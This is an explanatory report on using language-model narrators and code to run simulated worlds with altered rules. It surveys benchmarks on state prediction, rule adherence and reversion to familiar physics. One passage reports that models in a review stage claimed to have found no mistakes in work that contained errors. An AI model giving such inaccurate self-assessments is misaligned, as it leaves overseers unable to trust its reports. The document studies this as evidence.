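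Since the redesign, entities and components no longer need a clock. A world with a midnight rule does need one, and whoever builds that world has to choose it carefully. United Nations University's builder offers a clock that advances by a fixed amount, one whose steps vary with the hour, and one for which a language model determines how much time has passed. The last kind could postpone the halving indefinitely if the model never advances the time to midnight.

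### Ready-made game masters and versions

Concordia calls a ready-made combination of components a prefab. The United Nations University documentation lists 15 game master prefabs, including some for interviews, psychology experiments and social media. Three of them show how differently a game master can settle an outcome:

- The **marketplace** game master runs trade between vendors and customers. The August 2025 release, version 2.1.0, added a component that handles the logic of buying and selling goods.
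- The **matrix game** version offers each player a short list of choices, such as cooperating or defecting, and a payoff table determines what each combination is worth. The narrator can describe the result but has no need to decide it.
- The **scripted** version produces predetermined events at set steps.

Ready-made game masters build in assumptions about the world. The matrix game is fairly safe for a changed social rule that fits in a payoff table, because the designer can enter any numbers. A marketplace is riskier for Ana's village. Real goods usually stay in a trader's inventory until somebody buys them, so a market component could easily preserve unsold grain even with no language model involved. A builder should leave some grain unsold overnight in a test run and check that half of it disappears.

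Version numbers matter for the same reason. United Nations University's builder installs Concordia 2.4.0 with two small patches to its game masters, and the university published the exact code that produced its results. Without that code, another team could install the standard 2.4.0 and unknowingly use slightly different game masters. Versions can also differ in which tasks they give to code and which to the language model. In version 2.1.0, the developers replaced some of the model calls that deliver observations with simple text editing, which gives the model fewer opportunities to alter what an agent sees.

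### Evaluation, drama and simulation

Vezhnevets and colleagues adapt the designer Ron Edwards's classification of tabletop role-playing games to distinguish three purposes a user might have. Evaluationists want to compare AI systems fairly, so they need standard scenarios and clear measures of success. A contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference, for example, used Concordia to test how well agents coped with unfamiliar social situations. Dramatists want a good story, so they might tell an antagonist, but not the protagonist, about events planned for the third act. Simulationists want to model real social or physical processes, in what Edwards called "a little pocket universe without fudging".

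The same software can serve all of these purposes, but Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that a single scenario can't serve them equally well. For example, they say that a game master that resolves events flexibly to make a satisfying story may undermine the physical consistency a Simulationist needs. In Ana's counterfactual world, the rule keeps halving her granary stock, however hard she has worked and whatever else is going on. A game master aiming for a good story might save her last sacks for the night her child falls ill, or make the whole stock vanish just as she refuses to help a beggar. Either event would improve the story, but it would make the experiment useless because the stock would no longer follow the rule.

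Builders of counterfactual worlds are closest to the Simulationists, but can't share all their goals. Vezhnevets and colleagues write that a Simulationist may want, among other things, predictive validity (accurate forecasts of the real world) and empirical grounding (behaviour based on real observations). Idle grain doesn't halve overnight in any real village, so nobody can check the simulation against one. That leaves causal consistency as the goal, which makes it more important that the narrator applies the rule every time.

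A builder can also easily add drama by accident. The United Nations University documentation describes one ready-made game master as combining a physical environment with a dramatic arc. A builder who wants consistent physics might pick it for the environment and get the dramatic arc too. Before using a ready-made game master, a builder should check its prompts for instructions to make events interesting, surprising or meaningful.

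### Two recent uses

United Nations University's builder lets users set up a scenario through a web form instead of writing Python. According to its documentation, even a standard scenario with two to four agents would otherwise take an estimated 1,100 to 1,300 lines of code. The builder has 38 templates, including a labour strike, a fishery and a flood evacuation. Users can choose one language model for the agents and another for the game master.

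The convenient form hides decisions that matter to anyone testing an altered rule. For example, the documentation describes the builder's "grounded variables" as a feature in which a language model reads the log of a finished simulation and extracts the history of each variable. That may be good enough for following morale in a labour dispute. But for Ana's grain, one language model would write the story and another would estimate from it how many sacks there were, without any code having enforced the rule.

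The 2026 attitude-change simulations left much less to the narrator. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* recreated three classic psychology experiments in scenes of two-minute turns, with agents that reasoned according to one of three psychological theories. In one experiment, a participant performs a tedious task and then agrees, for either $5 or $200, to tell the next participant, Bob, that it was enjoyable. In the original study, people paid less later rated the task as more enjoyable, supposedly because the payment was too small to justify the lie.

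At first, the agents' modern attitudes interfered with the experiments. Some treated turning pegs on a board as a meditative exercise, so they were never bored. In another experiment, where participants expect to eat a worm, some raised concerns about animal ethics or how the study was run. The researchers solved such problems by settling more facts in advance. They inserted memories stating that the participant found the task tedious, considered $5 very little and had agreed to talk to Bob. The game master still played Bob, but the researchers told it how Bob should respond.

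With these scenes in place, all three theory-based agents rated the task as more enjoyable after receiving $5 than after receiving $200. On a scale from −5 to +5, the agent based on cognitive dissonance theory gave average ratings of 0.92 after $5 and 0.09 after $200. A simpler agent without the theories gave 1.15 and 1.33, so the inserted memories don't explain the pattern by themselves. But the researchers kept adjusting the simulations until the expected effects appeared. The results show that the theories can produce these effects under suitable conditions, but they are much weaker evidence that the theories are true of people.

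Inserted memories are useful in a world with altered rules because they don't depend on what a narrator considers plausible. An experimenter could insert the memory that Ana opened her granary this morning and found 8 sacks, and she would start the day believing the right number. But if the experimenter also inserts the memory that Ana has decided to give her grain away from now on, the experimenter can no longer tell from the simulation whether the rule would have led her to do so.

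## Choosing between a narrator, program code and a mixture

A builder can have a language model narrator decide every outcome, write code that determines every outcome, or combine the two. In the village where idle grain halves overnight, code could halve the grain while a narrator decides how the neighbours react to a refused loan. The choice affects which actions agents can try, how much a run costs, whether a second run gives the same outcomes, and how easily the world can revert to familiar rules.

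### Umpires, tables and judgement

Prussian officers in the nineteenth century trained with a war game called Kriegsspiel, in which an umpire decided what each side's moves achieved. As Epstein recounts in *Thumb on the scale* (2026), umpires in the 1820s used tables and dice to work out results such as the effect of a cannon on a line of infantry. By the 1870s, many relied on their own judgement because the tables were too slow for real operations. War gamers call the table-based form rigid and the judgement-based form free. In a third form, called semi-rigid, the umpire may change the result that the rules produce.

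A narrator with full control is a free umpire, who decides outcomes by judgement. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) used language models to automate open-ended games, which it contrasted with games where players pick from fixed options and the rules dictate the consequences. Judgement makes open-ended play possible, but rulings can be inconsistent.

Epstein measured this variation using 378 actions from nine scripted games. Players had stated the odds that each action would work. Under rigid adjudication, a formula turned those odds into the number that a 20-sided die had to reach. Under semi-rigid adjudication, a language model could adjust the formula's number, and under free adjudication it chose the number itself. All three methods used the same dice rolls. In one case, a player claimed a 60% chance and rolled a 10. That was enough under the formula, but Gemini 3.1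 Pro set the target at 12, so the action failed.

When each model ruled on the same actions a second time, Claude Opus 5 changed 2.9% of outcomes under semi-rigid adjudication and 15.9% under free adjudication. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 6.1% and 13.5%. A comparison of two villages under free adjudication is therefore likely to show some differences even if the villages are identical.

Totals can hide these differences. A panel of four models changed 40 of the formula's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes rose by only 8 because most of the changes cancelled out. A narrator could similarly get the village's total grain about right but be wrong about which households go hungry.

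Epstein measured how stable the rulings were but not whether they were right. This matters in a counterfactual world, because a narrator could wrongly preserve Ana's idle grain every night and still be perfectly consistent.

### How well language models predict what happens next

A narrator that decides outcomes has to predict the next state of the world from the current state, the action and the rules. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to measure this ability systematically. It used 31 text games about everyday and elementary scientific tasks, whose own code recorded the state before and after each action. This produced 76,369 transitions, and the paper tested GPT-4 on 2,954 of them. On transitions where something changed, GPT-4 predicted the complete next state correctly at most 59.9% of the time.

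They also separated an action's direct effects from changes that the environment makes by itself. If a player turns on a tap, the tap being on is a direct effect, and the cup in the sink filling with water is an environmental change. GPT-4 correctly predicted at most 77.1% of the direct effects that changed something, but only 49.7% of the environmental changes. When it had to predict both together, it tended to focus on the action and leave other things unchanged. In Ana's village, this mistake would produce a reversion, because nobody's action causes the midnight halving.

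GPT-4 also made more errors when a change required arithmetic, such as updating a temperature. When it had to write out the full state, written rules raised its accuracy on environmental changes from about 24% to between 39% and 44%, depending on who had written the rules. The task was not unreasonably hard, since four of the researchers averaged 80% on a sample of transitions from five games where GPT-4 did especially badly, compared with 49% for GPT-4.

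Wang and colleagues then estimated accuracy over a longer game. If each step has a 59.9% chance of being right, the chance of getting ten in a row right is 0.599¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This calculation assumes that every step is as hard as the ones where something changes, that errors are independent, and that a single error spoils the rest of the run. The 59.9% figure also comes from a test in which GPT-4 always started from the correct previous state. In a real run, the model would start from its own last answer, including any mistakes.

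Those assumptions could make the estimate too pessimistic or too optimistic. An incorrect sack count affects every later count, but a misplaced lamp may never matter again. Two later studies suggest that errors don't always accumulate as quickly as the multiplication implies. In *Grid-Bench* (2026), models received the starting state of a small world and a series of events, and had to report the complete final state. GPT-5.6 Sol was right 95% of the time after one event and 13% after 64. If every event carried an independent 5% risk of error, the figure after 64 would be about 4%. Even at 13%, though, the simulation is of little use as a record of who owns what.

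Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, tested whether errors in a simulation affected what agents achieved. They trained small models to simulate particular environments, had agents carry out tasks in the simulations, and replayed the same actions in the real environments. For household tasks, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as agents working directly in the real environment. For an online shop with many different products and searches, the figure was 67%. A language model can therefore keep a narrow, well-structured world fairly consistent after training on many examples of it. A village with invented rules has no such examples unless somebody programs it first, and the program can then simulate the village without the model.

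### How far the figures have moved

Later studies mostly use different tests, so comparing their scores with 59.9% doesn't measure progress directly. *RLVR-World* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) did reuse the same text games, but to train a much smaller model, which was still worse than GPT-4 at predicting changes. Newer general-purpose models seem better at short, clearly specified steps. With three examples in its prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted 77% of next states exactly in Li and colleagues' household environment and 49% in a text adventure, although some of the errors in the text adventure may only have been differences in wording.

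Changes that spread are still very difficult for language models to predict. *GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on predicting an environment's response to an action, given everything that had happened so far. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 49.6% of tasks right, and there were 631 tasks that no model solved. When a change had to carry over to objects that depended on it, the models averaged 5.1%. A gift of grain is this kind of change, because it alters Ana's stock, Tomas's stock, which sacks will halve at midnight, and what each household can eat tomorrow.

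Results also depend heavily on how much the model reasons before answering. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) had models predict a program's output and the values it would hold partway through. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74.8% with high reasoning and 25.2% with reasoning off. *EnvSimBench* (2026) gave seven models the code that defined each action's effects and tested them with reasoning off. When the action changed the state, the best models scored only 22% to 23% on the benchmark's main measure. Builders who turn off the narrator's reasoning to save money may therefore lose most of its accuracy. If the code for an action already exists, running it always gives the right answer.

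Clear rules still help newer models. In a small grid world, *Foundation Models as World Models* (2025) found that models predicted moves more accurately when the prompt stated the movement rules than when they had to rely on background knowledge. But a model that predicts single steps accurately can still be unreliable over a long run, as the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) also concludes.

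### What goes wrong when a narrator runs a game

Predicting states is only part of a game master's work, since it also has to tell a story and respond to players. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *RPGBench*, had eight models run short role-playing games with explicit rules. In each round, the model listed the events that occurred, wrote the narration and updated numbers such as a character's skill or trust. Code then checked for two kinds of error:

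- **Event condition errors**, where an event happens although its conditions are not met, or succeeds when it should fail. In the village, this would include halving grain that changed hands that day.
- **Variable update errors**, where the numbers don't change as the event requires. For example, the narrator might say that Ana's idle grain has halved but leave her stock at 16.

Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, completing 76.5% of rounds without either type of error. An automated judge rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stories the most interesting, but only 11.3% of its rounds were error-free. It mainly struggled to keep track of variables, getting 30.8% of them wrong, while its 6.2% rate of event condition errors was the lowest of the eight models. Both models are long out of date, but the pattern is useful to builders because tracking variables is the easiest part of the job to hand over to code.

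Human readers would not have been able to tell from the quality of the stories how reliably each model followed the rules. In a smaller comparison, people rated stories from Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as equally interesting, though one model followed the rules far more reliably.

*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested longer games in 100 worlds based on film plots. Each world had a list of facts and plot rules, such as that one event must happen before another. A second language model played a character who tried to get around them. An automated auditor checked each of the narrator's replies for conflicts and ended the game if it confirmed one. With GPT-5.2, the best of six narrators, 42% of games lasted 20 turns. If the risk was the same on every turn, that corresponds to a game-ending mistake on about 4% of turns.

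Conflicts with established facts were the most common problem, appearing in 40% to 68% of games depending on the model. Ma and colleagues describe four typical failures:

- The narrator contradicts a fact. For example, a character who is on a bridge suddenly stands in a doorway.
- It reveals something too early, such as a villain's identity before anyone could know it.
- It rewrites the past to undo what a player did. After a player identifies a suspect, the narrator claims the suspect was never there.
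- It ignores the player's action. A player starts a self-destruct sequence and the story simply carries on.

Ignoring or undoing an action would be especially damaging in the grain village. If Ana gives Tomas her sacks at dusk and the narrator ignores the gift, her grain will halve at midnight when it should have survived. The agents would then have false evidence about whether giving works, even though the error isn't a reversion.

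The hostile player accounts for only some of the failures. Ma and colleagues also tested GPT-4o-mini with a cooperative player. Games lasted 46 turns on average instead of 22, and 19 out of 100 reached the 100-turn limit instead of 3, but the share of games with fact conflicts fell only from 60% to 56%. Villagers are probably between the two players, since they aren't trying to break the story but have a reason to look for loopholes in the grain rule.

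Better memory didn't solve the problem either. A system that organised GPT-4o-mini's memory reduced conflicts with plot rules from 26% of games to 4%, but left fact conflicts almost unchanged. The narrator ignored or mishandled the player's actions in 38% of games, up from 13%, possibly because the memory system had left details out of its summaries.

### Worlds written as programs

A builder can ask a language model to write the world's rules as a program, then run the program instead of asking the model for each outcome. *TESS* (2026), a planning system for simulated robots, takes this approach because calling a language model for every change is expensive and produces hallucinations. Its model writes one Python function for each type of action that updates a structured description of the scene.

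A direct copy of this design would miss the midnight halving, so the village's program also needs a function that runs every night. It is better to program what it means to hold grain than to write separate functions for selling, giving and swapping. Otherwise, the program may have no function for other uses of grain, such as paying a debt.

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) tested how accurately a language model can turn written rules into a working program. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game and records of five matches. The model wrote Python code for the legal moves, the effects of each move and the end of the game. The researchers' system turned the match records into unit tests, small automatic checks of whether a program gives the expected result. When a test failed, the model received the error message and revised the code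 until every test passed or it ran out of attempts.

Four of the ten games were new, so the model could not have memorised a program for them. They included altered versions of chess and noughts and crosses, which resemble a counterfactual world because most but not all of their rules are familiar. The model produced correct programs for all five games in which players can see everything. For the two new games with hidden information, one program predicted every test transition correctly and the other predicted about 98% correctly. The approach failed on gin rummy, a familiar card game with a complicated scoring procedure, where the program got fewer than 80% of test transitions right even after 500 model calls.

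These results are encouraging for the grain rule, which is much simpler than gin rummy. But Lehrach and colleagues already had working versions of every game, and used them to produce the match records. The designer of an invented village has no such version, and has to work out the expected outcomes for the tests by hand, such as 16 idle sacks becoming 8 overnight. A language model that writes the program could also build in a familiar assumption, for example by halving the grain in people's houses but not the flour in the mill. In code, though, this mistake stays in one place, where a reviewer can find and correct it, instead of appearing unpredictably in the middle of a story.

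LongChang, an automated system that Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, applies this approach to altered physics. A language model designs scenes with balls and boxes and specifies which law differs from ours. MuJoCo, a standard physics simulator, then runs them. The main set has one ordinary scene and 14 scenes with one altered law each, including:

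- Heavier objects fall more slowly. Downward acceleration is proportional to 1/√*m*, where *m* is the object's mass, so an object four times as heavy accelerates half as much.
- Gravity grows and shrinks by 30% in a six-second cycle.
- A constant force drives a red ball north, but pushing or throwing any movable object switches the force off for a while.

Under both the red ball law and the grain rule, what happens now depends on what somebody did earlier. Code can handle this easily by storing the time of the last push or, in the village, of the last change of hands.

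When the designing model proposes new scenes, automated tests check that objects behave as the altered law requires. Another model reviews the program and the test results, and the designing model must revise anything that fails. A builder could check the village the same way before any agent enters it. The tests would leave grain idle for a night, swap it, store it as flour, and move it to another barn, comparing each result with the rule document.

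Agents in a world run by code can do more than choose from a short list of actions. In LongChang, they can design their own equipment, such as a pendulum to measure whether gravity is tilted, because the simulator can use general laws of motion to calculate how each device moves. However, a language model still has to approve each device before it enters the scene. There is also no comparable simulator for gratitude or reputation.

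Correctly enforcing a law also doesn't ensure that agents notice it. LongChang's agents received no hint that anything was unusual. Of 12 models, only GPT-6 Astra correctly identified altered laws and supported its conclusions with experiments, and it did so in 16.7% of runs. A researcher who wants to study how villagers respond to the grain rule, rather than whether they can discover it, should therefore tell them about it at the start.

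### Letting a model propose and code check

Huang, Li and Fang (2026), in *Orchestrated Reality*, describe a mixture in which a language model proposes changes to the world and code decides whether to accept them. The state of the world is a collection of structured files recording, for example, where each character is and what they own. Each turn has four steps:

1. **Plan:** the system collects the parts of the state that are relevant to the player's action.
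2. **Diff:** the language model writes a description for the player and a list of proposed changes to the files.
3. **Validate:** the system checks that each change has the right format, that the character responsible is allowed to make it, and that it follows the game's rules.
4. **Apply:** the system saves the changes that passed and adds them to a permanent log.

In the village, suppose Ana tries to give Tomas 20 sacks when she has only 16. The model might propose the transfer, but the validation step would reject it. A reviewer could also use the log to trace every sack back to the harvest.

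The system's main weakness is that it checks the files but not the prose. Huang and colleagues report a character whose missing finger moved from one hand to the other over a 24-turn session, because the files didn't record which hand it was. Recording more details helps only if the prose matches the record. The file could correctly record that Ana has 8 sacks while the narrator tells her that she finds 16. Ana sees only the description, so she will plan her day around 16 sacks.

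Validation also can't catch a change that the model fails to propose. Idle grain is supposed to halve at midnight, but if the model doesn't propose that change to Ana's stock, the system has nothing to check. Huang and colleagues' design includes scheduled events, so a builder could use the clock to trigger the halving instead of relying on the model.

There is little evidence yet of how much this design improves consistency. Huang and colleagues present 15 episodes from real play to illustrate how the design works, and describe informal use by about five testers. They also ran a pilot comparison with simpler systems, but it covered only one to three scenes, and the automated judge's scores varied too much for them to report an effect size. They tested mainly with models from one provider.

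In another mixture, modelled on semi-rigid umpires, code calculates an outcome that the narrator may overrule. How often the narrator does so depends on the model. In Epstein's experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept the formula's number in 92.9% of semi-rigid rulings, while Claude Opus 5, given the same instructions, kept it in only 16.4%. Letting the narrator make exceptions is useful when a formula is only a rough guide. The grain rule is exact, so letting the narrator overrule it would only create chances to revert to the familiar rule.

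When rules are exact, it is safer for code to calculate the outcome first and for the narrator to describe it. The narrator can still report the wrong number, but a program can check the numbers in its text against the stored ones.

### Which to use for the grain village

The options differ as follows:

| Who decides | Unforeseen actions | Cost | Repeatability | Where familiar rules can return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
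| Narrator alone | Always gives some outcome | Model calls on every turn | Outcomes vary between runs | Any event, number or description |
| Code alone | Handles only what its rules cover | Mostly the work of writing and testing | Same inputs and random numbers give the same outcome | Mistakes in the program |
| Narrator proposes, code checks | Handles those it can express as changes to the stored state | Model calls on every turn, plus writing the checks | Varies with the proposals | Missing proposals, gaps in the checks, and prose |
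| Narrator interprets, code calculates, narrator describes | Handles those it can translate into terms the code accepts | Model calls on every turn, plus writing the code | Calculations repeat exactly if the interpretation does | Interpretation and prose |

The number of model calls needed to write a game as code varies widely. For the two new games with hidden information, Lehrach and colleagues' system averaged 6 calls for one program and 144 for the other. Each program could then run any number of games without calling the model again. A narrated run is harder to repeat exactly. Huang and colleagues note that the system must save every model reply and play it back, because asking the model again may produce a different reply.

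Code should do the halving that the physical rule requires. The simulation would record who holds each sack and when it last changed hands in a grounded variable that is updated every night. A narrator is still useful for interpreting actions. If Ana lowers a sack into Tomas's garden on a rope and he carries it indoors, the narrator can record this as a transfer of one sack. Code then updates both stocks, halves whatever is idle at midnight, and gives the narrator the new amounts to describe.

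The interpretation step needs the most attention because the narrator may apply ordinary ideas about ownership there. In our world, people can sell goods by agreement without moving them, so the narrator may record a transfer when Mara and Tomas only announce a swap, even though the rule document doesn't count that as a transfer. The prompt for this step should therefore include the document's definition of holding a sack, and the log should include the narrator's reason for each decision.

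A narrator has to enforce most of the rule that gifts create no claim. Code can enforce the formal part, for example by having the village elder reject every demand to return a gift. But neighbours can show disapproval in too many ways to list, from a cold greeting to a missing invitation. The builder can still use code to limit the information the narrator receives. When Tomas refuses to lend Mara his cart, the system can leave her earlier gift out of the prompt that determines how background villagers react, so the narrator has no basis for calling him ungrateful. This stops working once somebody mentions the gift. If Mara complains in the square about all the grain she gave him, the prompt has to include the gift, and only the written rule is left to keep the narrator from having the villagers treat Tomas as ungrateful.

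## Evidence that models return to familiar physics and social rules

### Why a narrator would revert

An altered rule covers only a small part of what a narrator has to write. When Ana opens her granary in the morning, the rule about idle grain determines how many sacks she finds, but not how the grain smells, what her neighbour says about the harvest, or whether a merchant in the square is hoarding grain to sell in spring. The narrator fills in these details with whatever its training makes likely, and in most human writing, grain that is in the barn at night is still there in the morning. The written rule can counter that expectation when the narrator counts the sacks, but nothing counters it when the narrator invents the merchant, whose plan works only if stored grain keeps.

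A reversion affects later turns because the event statement stays in the game master's memory. Suppose Ana leaves 16 sacks idle for three nights. Under the altered rule, she should find 8, 4 and 2 sacks on successive mornings. If the narrator reverts on the first night and makes no other mistakes, she finds 16, 8 and 4, which is twice the correct number each morning.

The memory now also contains a sentence in which idle grain survived the night, and the narrator may follow that precedent. Suppose, using invented figures, that the narrator reverts on 5% of nights after a night when it followed the rule, but on 50% of nights after a reversion. In the long run, the share of nights with a reversion, *r*, satisfies *r* = 0.05(1 − *r*) + 0.5*r*, which gives about 9%, nearly double the 5% expected without feedback. The reversions also come in runs of two nights on average. A test that starts every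 turn from a clean record would not detect this feedback.

Reversion also differs from random error. A narrator that is bad at counting will report 7 sacks on some mornings and 9 on others, and averaging over many runs removes most of the noise. But suppose a narrator starts each night from the correct 16 sacks, then reports an unchanged 16 on one morning in ten and the correct 8 on the rest. Its average is 8.8, and more runs won't bring that down to 8. The error always makes the altered village look more like the ordinary one, which shrinks the difference the researcher wants to measure. To show that models revert, a study must therefore show that their wrong answers are the ones the familiar rule would give, not just that they make many errors.

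### Zhang's three parallel worlds

Zhang's test, published in July 2026, comes fairly close to that standard, because it sorts some of the wrong answers by whether standard physics would produce them. It used three worlds:

- **The F = mv world**, where a steady push gives a steady speed. One of the observations describes a block that moves at its full pace the instant somebody starts pulling it.
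- **Aristotelian mechanics**, a real historical theory. Heavier bodies fall faster, a cart stops soon after the pusher lets go, smoke and flame rise of their own accord, and the Sun and stars follow separate rules. Models have read about this theory many times, mostly in texts that explain why it is wrong.
- **Decay World**, where every measurable quantity in a closed system loses 1% of its value per second. A pendulum's swing, the temperature of a sealed cup, the spin of a top and the radius of a marble's orbit all shrink at the same rate, without friction or any other cause. A spring that swings 10 cm at the start swings 3.7 cm after 100 seconds, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37.

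Zhang gave the models 10 to 12 observations in everyday language without telling them the underlying rules. Each model then went through four stages. It first worked out rules that explained the observations (induction), then rewrote them so that somebody else could apply them (formulation). Next, it used the rewritten rules to predict what would happen in new situations, and finally it reviewed its work for mistakes. Each stage took place in a new session, where the model saw only the final text of its earlier answers. Two language models judged the results, and a person settled their disagreements.

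A trial passed only if the model succeeded at the first three stages, including every prediction. In the first two worlds, its rules also had to form a compact and well-organised set. Each model had five trials per world:

| World | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = mv | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotelian mechanics | 2 | 4 | 0 | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 15 |

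Only some of the failures came from returning to familiar physics. In the F = mv world, GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five trials but failed three of them because its rules were repetitive or badly organised. Claude's two failures came from dropping or distorting a rule while rewriting it. Only Gemini's four failures involved bringing back F = ma, and in three of those trials it still got every prediction right. Learned physics played a larger part in the Aristotelian world, where Gemini failed the induction stage in four of its five trials, bringing in Newtonian ideas instead of working out Aristotelian ones.

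In every world, the models usually reported finding no mistakes at the review stage, even when the first three stages contained some. They did so in 5 of 6 such trials for F = mv, 7 of 9 for Aristotelian mechanics and 10 of 15 for Decay World. A narrator's assurance that it has followed the rules is therefore very weak evidence that it has.

### The right direction and the wrong amount

The clearest evidence of reversion comes from the numerical predictions in Decay World. The models made 60 of these, four in each trial, and got 37 right. In the other 23, they predicted the right direction of change but the wrong amount, and Zhang found that the amount came from a relation in standard physics. In the F = mv world, none of the 45 numerical predictions had this kind of error.

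Most often, the models assumed that the decay applied to energy and calculated everything else from that. In ordinary physics, a spring's energy is proportional to the square of its swing, so if the energy falls by 1% per second, the swing falls by only about 0.5%. After 100 seconds, the spring's swing is then about 6 cm instead of 3.7 cm. A casual reader would miss the error because the swing still shrinks, as it should in this world.

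This problem rarely showed in the models' written rules. Eight of the 15 trials failed at the induction stage, but only one failed because the model treated a hidden quantity, such as energy, as the thing that was really decaying. More often, a model described the decay of the spring, the cup and the top separately and didn't recognise that they all shared one rate. A model can apparently leave energy out of its rules and still use it in its calculations. A narrator could likewise repeat the grain rule accurately and then get the sacks wrong.

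This happened in Decay World but not in the F = mv world. Zhang attributes the difference to Decay World's single rule having to apply across four areas of physics. In the F = mv world, a model needs little physics beyond the one equation it replaces. Decay World changes quantities that ordinary physics connects through many other equations, and the model can revert to any of them.

However, the worlds also differ in other ways. Nothing in Decay World causes the loss, which may lead a model to supply a cause. The models also entered the prediction stage with worse rules, since 11 of the 15 rewritten rule sets had failed Zhang's criteria. Bad rules can't be the whole explanation, because the four trials with satisfactory rewritten rules also failed at the prediction stage. But five trials per model are too few to show how much each difference contributed.

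The grain rule is more like Decay World than F = mv. It covers grain, flour and bread, which spoil at different rates in our world. A narrator might apply the rule that idle food shrinks overnight, but remove half of the bread and only a little of the flour, because flour keeps for months. A reviewer who only checks that idle stores shrink would miss this return to familiar physics.

### Four kinds of leak

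In the Aristotelian world, Zhang barred the models from using modern terms such as inertia, density and gravity. The human audit found that they still used Newtonian physics in four ways. The last column below adds an invented equivalent for the grain village.

| Kind of leak | Example from Zhang's test | What it might look like in the village |
|---|---|---|
| A barred idea in other words | Claude called some bodies "denser" | The narrator avoids saying that grain keeps, but calls Ana "well provided for until spring" |
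| An imported concept | Claude wrote that a body speeds up, slows down or holds steady, although no observation showed a fall changing speed | Merchants offer a better price for delivery in three months |
| A known answer showing through | Claude had a feather fall straight down in an airless chamber, when an Aristotelian should reject the idea of a vacuum | Ana seals her grain in a jar, and the narrator says that this preserves it |
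| A missing concept | Gemini had no account of why an arrow keeps flying, so it had the arrow drop straight down | The narrator doesn't see why neighbours would swap equal amounts of grain, and has onlookers laugh at them |

The first two kinds are the hardest to catch because they contain none of the forbidden words. Zhang counts the last as a Newtonian leak, but it is doubtful evidence of reversion. In Newtonian physics an arrow keeps moving after it leaves the bow, so Gemini's arrow broke both the Newtonian rule and the Aristotelian one. Zhang also counts a passage where Claude promised not to import the standard answer about the feather. That passage shows that Claude knew the standard answer, but it doesn't show that Claude applied it.

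### Searching for a hidden law

In two larger tests, models must also discover altered laws, but the scores on both are weaker evidence of reversion than they appear. In Wiemann's *DiscoverPhysics*, a model gets up to 16 rounds of experiments and a warning in the prompt that the physics may differ from ours. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the eleven models, passed 26.4% of the 22 worlds on a single attempt and half of them with five attempts at each. GPT-5.5 passed 21.7%, or 36.4% with five attempts.

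One failed answer looks like a simple return to familiar physics. In a counterfactual world with an extra dimension, the force takes a different form at different distances. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b proposed that the force always weakens with the square of the distance, as gravity does in our world, and added a drag that the counterfactual world doesn't have.

But the strongest models usually failed for reasons other than prior knowledge. Claude Opus 4.7 classified 50 failed runs, from itself and GPT-5.5, by where the reasoning went wrong. It attributed 16 to faulty code for a sound idea, 15 to wrong inferences from the data, and 10 to not acting on contradictions that the model had noticed or been given. It attributed only 8 to prior knowledge, meaning that the model had never considered the right kind of law, and the last one to a missed signal in the data.

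These categories may hide some reversions. In a world with invisible matter, Claude Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times greater than the visible particles could explain, and attributed the excess to noise and chaotic close encounters. The analysis classifies this as a failure to tell a real effect from noise, but the model could also have been explaining away evidence that its world was unusual. But a wrong law isn't always a familiar one. In the same world, GPT-5.5 invented a force that pulled everything towards the centre, which is no closer to ordinary gravity than the correct answer.

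Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *SCIGAME*, paired each altered law with its original, which makes it possible to compare the two directly. They used 20 classical laws from the history of science and 24 relations from papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026. To alter a law, they might change an exponent or make two inputs interact. In the main version of the test, a model received four observations and had to write down the formula. A strict success required accurate predictions and exactly the right formula. The percentages for three of the nine models were:

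| Model | Classical law, original | Classical law, altered | Recent law, original | Recent law, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.3 | 0 | 19.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.0 | 0 | 20.8 | 11.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66.7 | 0 | 20.8 | 9.7 |

The other six models also scored zero on the altered classical laws. Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiar laws keep models from accepting unfamiliar ones. This probably explains part of the result, because a model that recognises a classical law can write it down from memory.

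The results for recent laws suggest that memorisation isn't the whole explanation. These laws come from papers published after the models' reported training cutoffs, so the models should not have memorised them, yet altering them still cut success by about half. The altered formulas may be harder to work out from four observations. The two collections of laws were altered in different ways, so one effect can't be subtracted from the other.

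The strict standard also makes the zeros look worse. In nearly half of its failures, GPT-6 Astra had not recovered the exact equation. When it had eight observations and was judged only on the accuracy of its predictions, it succeeded on 65.3% of the altered recent laws. A model that fits the data with the wrong formula has failed to discover the law, but it hasn't necessarily returned to familiar physics.

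### When the model is told the rule

All three tests hide the rule, which is the main problem with applying their results to a narrator. A narrator has the rule in its prompt and only needs to apply it. Zhang makes the same distinction, noting that a test which stated F = mv at the start would measure deduction from a rule instead of induction. A model could be very bad at discovering that idle grain halves and still halve it reliably when told to. The prediction stage of Zhang's test is the part most like a narrator's work, because a model starts a new session with written rules and applies them to new cases. However, the model wrote those rules itself, and often wrote them badly.

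A second version of SciGame removes most of the discovery. Zhao and colleagues gave the models a formula containing both the original and the altered law, along with four observations that showed which one applied. For classical laws, GPT-5.5 succeeded 95.0% of the time with both original and altered laws. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.3% with original laws and 96.7% with altered ones, and GPT-6 Astra scored 81.7% and 88.3%. The models that had never recovered an altered classical law could usually apply one when the formula included it.

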